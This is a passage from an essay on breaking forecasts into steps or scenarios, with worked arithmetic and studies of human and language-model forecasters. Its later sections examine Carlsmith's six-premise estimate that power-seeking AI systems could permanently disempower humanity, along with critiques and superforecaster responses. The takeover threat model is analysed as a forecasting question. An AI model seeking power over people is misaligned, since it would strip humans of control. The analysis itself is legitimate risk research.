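
A forecaster can also split a question into scenarios instead of steps. Suppose she wants the chance that a fusion plant will open on schedule. She thinks it is 70% if the government pays for the plant and 20% if it doesn't, and she gives government funding a 50% chance. Her forecast is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

This is a weighted average, so it must fall between her lowest and highest estimates for the scenarios. Many cautious estimates therefore can't push the result towards zero the way they can when multiplied in a long chain of steps.

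Averaging can also reduce random error. Suppose each of her two scenario estimates has a typical error of 10 percentage points, the errors are independent, and she knows that the chance of funding is exactly 50%. The typical error in her forecast is then

√(0.5² × 10² + 0.5² × 10²) = 7.1 points

If she also has to estimate the chance of funding, with the same typical error, the figure rises to 8.8 points. If her typical error on funding is 20 points, the figure rises to 12.6, so a direct estimate with a typical error of 10 would be more accurate.

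Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher tested this method in two experiments, reported in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (1996). Using 32 general-knowledge questions, they compared probabilities that graduate business students gave directly with ones calculated from conditional probabilities. The calculated probabilities were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers attribute the benefit to the calculation reducing random errors in the students' answers.

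That explanation should apply to forecasts too, since people's answers about the future are also partly random. But averaging scenarios, like averaging reference classes, doesn't remove an error they all share.

She also has to decide how many scenarios to use. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines how this number affects the precision of a forecast. If she uses four equally likely scenarios, with independent errors that are typically 10 points each, the typical error in their average would be 5 points. But she may know less about such specific scenarios, and if the typical error in each rises to 20 points, the typical error in the average is back to 10.

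Decomposition can also affect calibration, which is how well a forecaster's stated uncertainty matches her record. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges contain the right answer 90% of the time. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) studied this by asking people for five points on a probability distribution, instead of a single guess, for each of several almanac quantities or for each quantity's components.

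A forecaster who combines ranges in this way has to know how strongly her errors are correlated. If she assumed that the errors in the three parts above were independent, she would expect the product to be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If the errors all had the same cause, the correct factor would be 8, and her range would be much too narrow even if her central estimate was reasonable.

### Forecasting what an adversary will do

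Gomez and colleagues tested decomposition on real forecasts. In April 2019 they asked 96 people in Spain about three decisions that might happen in the next 30 days. Would Theresa May, then the British prime minister, call an election? Would the head of Coca-Cola announce a cannabis-based drink? Would the tennis player Rafael Nadal take part in a hard-court competition? Participants earned more if their forecasts were accurate. They completed four tasks for each question:

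1. Estimate the probability that the person will act.
2. Estimate the lowest chance of success at which the person would be willing to act.
3. Estimate the person's actual chance of success.
4. Estimate the probability that the person will act again, with the option of changing the first answer.

The second and third answers can be combined into a forecast. Suppose a participant thinks May would call an election only if she had at least a 60% chance of winning, and puts her actual chance at 40%. May then seems unlikely to call one. The researchers tried four rules for turning such answers into a probability.

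| Rule | How it works | Forecast in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict comparison | 100% if the chance of success is above the minimum, 0% if below, 50% if equal | 0% |
| Comparison with uncertainty | The probability that the chance of success is really above the minimum, allowing for errors in the estimates | 16%, if the typical error in the gap is 20 points |
| Ratio | 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6) | 40% |
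| Logit | e^0.4/(e^0.4 + e^0.6) | 45% |

For the second rule, the researchers assumed smaller errors when participants said they knew the subject well.

Strict comparison gave worse Brier scores than the participants' first direct estimates, because it nearly always gives 0% or 100%. The other three rules gave better scores than the direct estimates, with little difference between them. But about half the forecasts from each of the four rules still scored worse than 0.25, which is what someone would get by answering 50%. (Brier scores from here on use the scale from 0 to 1.)

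The improvement may have come partly from making the forecasts more cautious. The logit rule keeps every forecast between 27% and 73%. Gomez and colleagues found that the rules seemed to help the worst forecasters and harm the best ones, but moving everyone's direct estimates towards 50% would have the same effect. To isolate the benefit of decomposition, researchers would need to compare the rules with direct estimates adjusted in that way.

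The participants often contradicted themselves. In about 30% of cases, the first direct estimate was on the opposite side of 50% from what the answers to the second and third tasks implied. For example, someone might say that May would probably call an election but that her chance of winning was below the minimum she would accept. Nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves in this way at least once.

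Even so, 69% of participants did not revise their direct estimates after the exercise. When people revised, their Brier scores improved by an average of 0.05, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. If 31% of all estimates improved by that much and the rest stayed the same, the average gain would be only about 0.016.

This result doesn't show that the other participants would have gained by revising, because people chose whether to revise. All 96 participants also did the decomposition tasks. Without a group that answered the direct question twice and did no decomposition, we can't tell how much of the gain came from decomposition and how much from a second try. The study collected 288 sets of answers, but they covered only three events, so a method that happened to move forecasts in the right direction on those three would look better than it was.

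### Experiments with language models

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 instructions with a plain request for a probability. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. This table shows some results from the main analysis.

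| Type of instruction | Average distance of forecasts from 50% | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.4 points | – |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would have the outcome | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Start from a base rate | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Split the time period | 16.2 points | −0.008 |
| Use several reference classes | 13.9 points | −0.004 |
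| Split the event | 16.7 points | +0.007 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

Asking models to split the event made their forecasts bolder but not more accurate. The score worsened slightly, but this could easily have been due to chance. In this analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, none of the 37 instructions significantly improved accuracy, and the instruction to use Bayesian reasoning significantly reduced it.

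The evidence for base-rate instructions was slightly stronger. Starting from a base rate and thinking of 100 similar cases both produced statistically significant improvements in a simpler analysis, but that analysis ignored differences between questions and models. The improvements were also small, at 0.016 and 0.019.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising instructions and added two models trained to reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini. No combination produced a reliable gain in accuracy. One set of instructions, written by superforecasters, asked the models for new odds assuming that each of two or three related statements was true. These instructions worsened the Brier score by 0.023.

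None of these models is current, so the results may not hold for newer ones. A stronger model might handle conditional probabilities better. But it might also break questions into parts without being asked, in which case an instruction to do so would add little.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and gave them more help. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched the sub-questions online and forecast their answers. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using this material and GPT-5's earlier research on the main question. The sub-questions improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132.

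When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 500 questions, the forecasts with sub-questions scored better 94.4% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't show that decomposition caused it, because GPT-5 also did extra research for the sub-questions, most of it two days later. A fairer comparison would have given GPT-5 the same extra time and effort to research the main question.

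One component of the score measures calibration error, and another measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, with higher values being better. Adding sub-questions reduced calibration error from 0.026 to 0.008 but also reduced the second measure from 0.091 to 0.083, for a net gain of about 0.01 (0.018 − 0.008). The sub-questions seem to have made the probabilities more realistic without helping the model tell which events would happen. Correcting the original forecasts for their usual errors might alone have achieved part of this improvement.

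Gemini 3 Pro also combined the answers by judgment instead of a formula, so the experiment does not test multiplying probabilities. It does suggest that recent models can benefit from researched answers to sub-questions, which is more than Schoenegger and colleagues found for instructions alone.

Any gain in accuracy from breaking a question down probably depends on choosing useful sub-questions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models can predict which sub-questions will matter to their own forecasts. It defines a crux as a sub-question on which a model's separate forecasts differ and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

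For each of 59 college basketball games, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 nano to predict the cruxes. They also had it write nine forecasts, which they compared in pairs to find the actual cruxes. They grouped cruxes with similar meanings. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2% when the researchers randomly shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels. Before one game, for example, the model predicted that free throws might be a crux, but one of the actual cruxes was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

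The researchers found a similar gap for 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, where the overlap was 39.9% and the shuffled figure was 70.9%. GPT-5 nano wrote those forecasts and GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes. The basketball result also went in the same direction for versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, so it isn't limited to one company's closed models.

Reber and colleagues didn't test whether finding the actual cruxes makes forecasts more accurate. Their definition of a crux leaves out any important sub-question on which all the forecasts agree, so a model could name sensible sub-questions and still do badly on their test. Another test they mention, CruxBench, scores a crux by how much its answer moves a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, only slightly above the 0.007 for a baseline that chose the time of the answer at random.

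### Reconciling two estimates

If a forecaster's direct and decomposed estimates differ and she can't tell which is better, she can average them. For example, a direct estimate of 6% and a decomposed estimate of 12% average to 9%. As with the reference classes in Human Forest, the average will score at least as well as the mean score of the two estimates.

If one estimate is more reliable, it should get more weight. When the errors are independent and neither estimate is biased, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by the square of each typical error. If the direct estimate has twice the typical error of the decomposed one, it gets a weight of 1/5, and the result is

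0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.8%

When one of two estimates is very low, the method of averaging them matters a great deal. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%. If the forecaster instead converts both to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root, she gets about 0.3%. The ordinary average stays close to half the higher estimate however small the lower one is, while the second method's result keeps falling as the lower estimate falls. Her choice of method should depend partly on how much she trusts the lower estimate, which comes from multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps.

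Averaging the two totals leaves the underlying judgments inconsistent. Suppose the 12% is the sum of a 7% chance that governments place large orders for plants and fusion transforms the economy, and a 5% chance that fusion transforms the economy without those orders. If she changes her overall estimate to 9%, the two parts still add up to 12%.

She can instead adjust all three figures until they are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. One method is to choose the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared changes from her original answers. Together, the parts exceed her direct estimate by 6 points, so each figure moves by 2 points. If she trusts the direct estimate less than the others, it should move further. In the last column, the direct estimate is assumed to have twice the typical error of the other figures, so it moves four times as far as each of them.

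| Judgment | Original | Adjusted, with equal trust | Adjusted, with less trust in the direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion transforms the economy with government orders | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Fusion transforms the economy without them | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Fusion transforms the economy at all | 6% | 8% | 10% |

With equal trust, the adjustment reduces the total squared error of the three forecasts by 0.0012 whatever happens. The total falls from 0.0110 to 0.0098 if fusion doesn't transform the economy, and from 1.7510 to 1.7498 if fusion transforms it with government orders. The reduction is the same if fusion transforms the economy without government orders.

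This guarantee covers only the three forecasts taken together, and the improvement is only 0.0012. If fusion doesn't transform the economy, the squared error of the overall forecast rises from 0.0036 to 0.0064. Coherent forecasts can also be very wrong. A forecaster who answered 50%, 30% and 80% would need no adjustment.

Another option, when there are several forecasters, is to rely on those whose answers are already coherent. Gomez and colleagues averaged the recomposed forecasts of participants who had been consistent on all three questions and got a Brier score of 0.194. That is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but averaging alone usually improves scores, so it is unclear how much the selection helped.

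Before using any of these methods, the forecaster should check why her estimates differ. Averaging and adjusting work best when the difference comes from random error. If her 12% counted the same route to success twice, a simple average would keep half of that mistake, so she would do better to correct the 12% first.

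## Two step-by-step arguments about advanced AI

Two well-known forecasts about advanced AI come from listing steps and multiplying their probabilities. One gave about a 5% chance that humanity would permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070, with catastrophic results. The other gave a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at least as cheaply as people. Critics said both were examples of the multiple-stage fallacy, although all three forecasters knew about it and had tried to avoid it.

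### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a common argument for worrying about AI. Power would help an AI system achieve most goals, so a very capable system whose goals conflict with ours might try to gain power over people and keep it. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, divided this argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

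| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at skills such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
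| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5%

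Carlsmith thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't change the original figures for the premises.

He was unsure of these numbers. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Because the total is the product of six probabilities, moderate changes in each can produce this range. If every premise is given 46%, the total is about 1%. At 61% each it is about 5%, and at 86% each it is about 40%.

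Carlsmith also warned that his estimate might suffer from the errors behind the multiple-stage fallacy, but pointed out that using very few premises, or none, can hide how many things have to happen.

### The same argument in fewer steps

In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises: powerful planning systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones then disempower humans badly enough to cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%.

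Comparing the long and short versions of Carlsmith's argument is one way to test whether merging neighbouring steps leaves the total unchanged. In the long version, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 32%, close to the short version's 35% for the merged step. High-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe multiply to 25%, compared with 20% in the short version. But Carlsmith was used to the six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so he didn't expect the exercise to remove much bias. Someone who had never seen the long version would provide a better test.

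He also turned the argument round to estimate the chance that humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe. The systems may not be feasible (35%). If they are, safe ones may not be much harder to build (65%). If they are much harder, the dangerous ones may still not cause a catastrophe (80%). Any one of these is enough, so the total is

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 95%

The positive version was mainly for readers who think it respectable to doubt any claim they are given. Such readers would give low probabilities in both versions, so their two totals would contradict each other.

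### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. He gave the three premises of the short version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because some catastrophes would not fit the premises.

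Soares's main objection to the method was that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. If the format fully explained the estimate, switching to three premises should have raised it to about 12.5%, but it stayed at 5%. This is only weak evidence in Carlsmith's favour, because he was trying to keep the versions consistent.

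Soares also tested himself. He guessed that his total would fall if he used all six premises, then quickly estimated each one to the nearest 5%. He gave 100% each to incentives and catastrophe, 85% to timelines, 90% to alignment difficulty, and 95% each to high-impact failures and disempowerment. The product was 69%, eight points lower than when he answered the same question in fewer steps, because two figures of 95% in the short version had each become about 90% in the long one.

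Soares did not think the positive version helped, because catastrophe still requires every premise to hold, so one false premise is enough for survival. He wanted Carlsmith to compare it with an argument in which survival requires many things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which were not Soares's own figures, would put the chance of survival at 22.5%.

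Carlsmith found the comparison helpful but replied, in notes alongside Soares's comments, that people might survive without all three. Suppose survival is certain if all three hold and has a 20% chance otherwise. The total is then

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2 = 38%

His broader reply was that some claims require many things to happen, and a low estimate is right for them. One example is being struck by lightning during a shark attack, just after winning the lottery. He thought a good argument should include each separate thing that has to happen and nothing more. If one underlying fact would make several premises true together, it should become a premise of its own. He considered three premises close to the minimum, because AI could arrive without being hard to control, and could be hard to control without killing everyone.

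He also doubted that he had left out many routes. A catastrophe of this kind almost has to involve high-impact failures and disempowerment. People might build dangerous systems without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity, or might mishandle systems that were easy to make safe, but he didn't think such cases made up close to half of the risk. Even if they did, adding them would only double his 5%, so missing routes can't explain most of his difference from Soares.

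Much of the difference between Soares and Carlsmith came from their beliefs about AI itself. Soares thought an AI system capable of a trillion dollars of damage would probably be capable of killing everyone, so there might be no smaller disaster to learn from. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this view and was considering a higher probability of disempowerment to reflect the connection, which would correct one of the errors Soares had warned about.

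Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about what people would do after a warning. Soares pointed to COVID, which had cost trillions of dollars but, he thought, had not persuaded governments to stop dangerous virus research. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted that countries had reacted strongly to much smaller nuclear accidents. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building similar systems.

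Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about the technical work. Soares thought that even if making AI safe wasn't extraordinarily hard, people would fail if they couldn't finish the work between the first sufficiently capable system and the first careless use of one. Carlsmith expected years of useful work on weaker systems before then. He attributed the gap to many separate points on which he gave some weight to an optimistic answer while Soares was more than 90% confident of a bad one.

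### Avoiding disaster or reaching safety

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related objection. He said players of strategy board games often aim for a position from which they will probably win. He wanted forecasters to think about AI the same way, by asking how humanity could reach a lasting state in which nobody would release a system that disempowers people. Carlsmith's premises instead describe the steps to a catastrophe, which encourages readers to consider whether one system, or a few, would cause it.

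The difference matters most when many organisations can build the technology. Suppose 20 companies each release a powerful system, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so safely. A reader who thinks about a typical company will see little danger, but the chance that all 20 succeed is only 36%. Lifland thought people would find it hard to allow for this when judging Carlsmith's premises, and would hesitate to assign the very high probabilities that it can justify.

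Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future was too broad, because it would also require estimating how people might misuse safe AI and the dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it was important to reach a state in which nobody releases such a system, and that his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland answered that a forecaster could leave out the other dangers and still ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

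Lifland's figures for the six premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. We can't tell from these figures how much the framing lowers estimates, because he gave no second set from someone who started with the path to safety.

### The superforecasters' answers

In 2023 Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters first answered alone, then discussed their views on a shared platform and could change their answers. This table compares their median final answers from May 2023 with Carlsmith's original figures.

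| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build these systems and find them hard to control. Their figures for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But their last three figures multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They apparently expected people to contain the damage, even if the technical problem was hard.

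The forecasters' 40% for catastrophe also lowers their product, for a different reason. Whether a future controlled by AI systems would be terrible depends partly on ethics, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters about that. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise their product to 0.5%.

It is tempting to conclude that multiplying lowered the superforecasters' estimate from 1% to 0.2%. But the 0.2% is a product of medians, which can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose three people judge two steps:

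| Forecaster | First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The two medians multiply to 4%, while the median product is 9%, even though no forecaster has contradicted themselves. Other answers would reverse the gap. If the forecasters had said 50% and 10%, 10% and 50%, and 50% and 50%, the medians would multiply to 25%, while the median product would be 5%.

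A separate question in the same exercise produced a figure of 6% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming somebody builds AGI by 2070. The superforecasters gave that assumption a 40% chance, so the chance of both is about 2.4%. That is not far above 1%, and the later date allows 130 more years for things to go wrong. The question also defined the technology differently, which may be why the forecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance and Carlsmith's kind of system 80%. Some of the gap could still be due to the multiplication, but it's impossible to tell how much from these answers.

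Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their long-range forecasts, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. The exercise did make him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, as did other evidence, such as market prices that didn't seem to reflect explosive growth from AI.

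### What individual reviewers' figures show

A cleaner test of the multiplication would compare the product of a person's premise probabilities with their direct estimate of the same event. The responses of twelve earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report, including Soares and Lifland, allow a rough version of this test. Nine of them gave clear figures for all six premises and an overall estimate. For eight of the nine, the overall estimate was within one percentage point of the product, so most of them probably calculated it by multiplying instead of estimating it directly.

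Kokotajlo was the exception. His probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He had said he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so his higher figure may correct for it, or it may include catastrophes that don't fit the premises. The others' overall estimates agreed with the products of their probabilities, but this isn't evidence that the products were right, since they may never have made a separate estimate.

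The figures are more useful for finding out where people disagree. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both gave an overall estimate of 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave a 10% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 95% chance of a high-impact failure if people built dangerous ones. The reviewer put these at 90% and 10%. News of rapid progress in AI should therefore worry Wallace much more than the reviewer, which nobody could have predicted from their totals.

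The overall estimates ranged from Soares's 77% or more down to the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002%. Comparing Thorstad with Kokotajlo shows how much of such a gap can come from a few premises:

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | How many times higher Kokotajlo's figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 75% | 1.03 |
| Incentives | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 0.1% | 750 |
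| High-impact failures | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 0.5% | 190 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 |

The products of Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's step probabilities differ by a factor of about two million, though the two almost agreed about when the technology would arrive. Their estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for a factor of more than 140,000. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems would seek power, and doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. Kokotajlo expected few useful warnings and a poor response to any that came. Debating timelines would therefore do little to narrow the gap between them.

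The chain also magnifies this disagreement. Both of Thorstad's very low figures may come from the same doubt about power-seeking. If so, learning that he was wrong about alignment difficulty should also raise his figure for disempowerment. His 0.5% is correct only if it already includes that adjustment.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The other forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest about AI. It defined transformative AGI as roughly AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This standard is demanding, since AI that outperformed people at everything but cost more wouldn't meet it, and neither would cheap AI that did only some tasks well.

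They listed five developments that would have to happen and five kinds of disruption the world would have to avoid. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well.

| Step by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AI equivalent to one person costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
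| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that they should multiply conditional probabilities. Sanders said their 46% for chips and power would have been far lower if they hadn't assumed success at the earlier steps. He also rejected the idea that 0.4% showed overconfidence. He argued that none of the individual forecasts was close to 0% or 100%, and that the product was small because they were uncertain about so many things.

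That defence works only if all ten steps are necessary and the probabilities already account for what earlier successes would reveal. Soares's objection to Carlsmith applies more strongly here, because ten steps at 50% each produce 0.1% whatever the subject. The figures in the table give the same total as ten steps at about 58% each. Sanders said that forecasts above 60% for the algorithms were completely reasonable, but that he struggled to justify anything near 100%. If he was equally reluctant to go near 100% on every step, the total could hardly have been high.

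### What critics said about the steps

One critic asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, since finding algorithms that would work with unlimited time and computing power seemed much more likely than that. Sanders explained that it was the chance of having algorithms by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. But separate steps cover learning speed and running cost, so a reader could easily count the same difficulty twice.

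The 40% estimate for fast learning had a similar problem. The critic pointed out that people learn most physical skills within ten years, and that a company can train thousands of copies of an AI system in parallel. Sanders agreed that learning speed would not have been an obstacle if AGI had existed in 2023. But if it arrived in 2038, it would have only a few years to learn almost every job. The probability of this step depends on when the algorithms arrive, so any single figure has to be an average over all possible dates.

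Sanders also doubted that parallel copies would help much with physical work. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself because it can simulate the game perfectly and see who won. Companies developing self-driving cars can't simulate roads that well, so they have to run fleets of real cars and pay people to supervise them. He expected many other jobs to involve the same slow and expensive feedback.

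The critic's most general objection was that success at one step can make up for failure at another. Suppose AGI becomes cheap enough when better algorithms and better hardware together cut its cost by a factor of 100. If each independently has a 50% chance of cutting the cost at least tenfold, the chance that both do is 25%. But a 50-fold cut from algorithms and a twofold cut from hardware would also be enough. If each is as likely to exceed tenfold by any given ratio as to fall short by that ratio, the chance of reaching the combined factor of 100 is 50%. With five such steps, the chance that every step reaches its own target is 3%, but the chance of reaching the combined target is still 50%.

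The critic later accepted that this was partly unfair, because the forecast had allowed for algorithms much more efficient than the brain when estimating the cost of running AGI. Sanders rejected several other views that the critic had attributed to the pair, including that AI would need to simulate neurons precisely. The two sides still disagreed about whether the targets for algorithms, learning, cost, robots and chips were five separate hurdles or parts of one broad trend.

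Another critic questioned the combined 62% chance of derailment from disruptions. The critic argued that if the first five steps had only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then if they did happen, it would probably be just before the deadline, leaving little time afterwards for a war or pandemic to interfere. Sanders clarified that the disruptions could come at any time, and that the percentages assumed a world otherwise on course to succeed.

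But the critic replied that in such a world, companies would be building enormous numbers of new chip factories, so an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most cutting-edge chips, might do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and said their estimate might be too closely tied to where factories are today. The students in the experiment on the 1992 election had similar trouble adjusting to a hypothetical result.

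The list also included events that could disrupt progress toward transformative AGI but none that could restore it. The same critic imagined adding three, such as an economic boom, each with a 5% chance of making transformative AGI possible by 2043. The chance that at least one would do so is 14%, which raises the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has only a 1% chance, the total is still about 3%.

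Those percentages are guesses, and the critic acknowledged a reason to keep them low, which is that delaying AI that would only just meet the date is easier than speeding up AI that would otherwise miss it by decades. But when a forecast is as low as 0.4%, even very unlikely routes outside the list can add more probability than the forecast itself. Sanders conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly given probability to some scenarios, and that including them would give "much higher numbers".

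### How later progress changes the product

The AI advances of 2025 and 2026 are most directly relevant to the algorithms, and to some extent to how quickly AI can learn. They are weaker evidence about robots, electricity, or how governments will react. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also allowed for massive progress that still fell short of their definition, so impressive new systems don't refute the forecast by themselves.

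How much such progress matters depends on which step it changes:

| Change to the original figures | New total |
|---|---|
| Algorithms are certain | 0.7% |
| Algorithms and fast learning are certain | 1.7% |
| Algorithms, fast learning and low running costs are certain | 10% |
| All five developments are certain | 38% |

Someone who became sure that researchers would find the algorithms could therefore keep the headline estimate of "less than 1%". Changing that estimate much would require evidence about what it costs to run a system that can do nearly everything a person can. The price of a weaker system is only indirect evidence, because the abilities it lacks may be the most expensive ones.

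Each year that passes without a disruption also raises the total slightly. If the risk is spread evenly over 20 years, three such years would raise the chance of avoiding disruption from 38% to about 44%, and the original total from 0.40% to 0.46%.

These calculations are probably wrong to leave the other figures unchanged. If algorithms improve faster than expected, investors may pay for more chips and robots, and AI may help to design both. Sanders was willing to count help from expensive or uneven AI, but he objected to assuming that an AGI had helped to build the chips needed to train it. There is a real disagreement about how much useful work weaker systems can do before AGI exists, and the ten steps do little to show it.

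### Steps that contain each other and steps that trade off

Carlsmith's chain is easier to defend because its last steps depend on one another. Permanently disempowering humanity would almost certainly do more than $1 trillion of damage, and the final catastrophe can't happen without it. Doing better on one of these steps can't make up for falling short on another. The targets for cheap AGI can offset one another, since better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware and lower costs can reduce the need for new power stations.

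Modest errors in the inputs also matter differently in the two cases. If Carlsmith had understated the probability of every premise except catastrophe by a tenth, his total should have been about 9% instead of 5%. That is a serious difference, but 9% is still far from Soares's estimate. Correcting the same error in the AGI forecast's five developments would raise its total only from 0.4% to 0.7%. For the total to reach 10% with the disruption probabilities unchanged, the five developments would need to average 77% instead of 40%. The forecast is therefore wrong by a large factor only if several of its estimates are far off or its list of steps has the wrong structure, and the critics gave reasons to suspect both.

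A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by merging the steps that can compensate for one another. She could estimate a range for what an hour of human-level AI work will cost in 2043, then find how much of that range lies below $25, instead of giving separate probabilities for algorithms, learning speed and running costs. She would still need to consider each source of savings, but a large gain from one could make up for a small gain from another.

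## Surveys and tournaments that ask about AI in more than one way

Carlsmith's critics could only guess how far his format had shaped his answer, because few people had answered the same question in another form. Large surveys can measure the effect of format directly by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen members of one population. A large difference between the answers must then come from the question, not the people.

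### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It received answers from 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a fourth round, which took place at the end of 2024. The results of that round came out only in September 2026.

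In every round, AI Impacts described the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, people could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts told respondents in both versions to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

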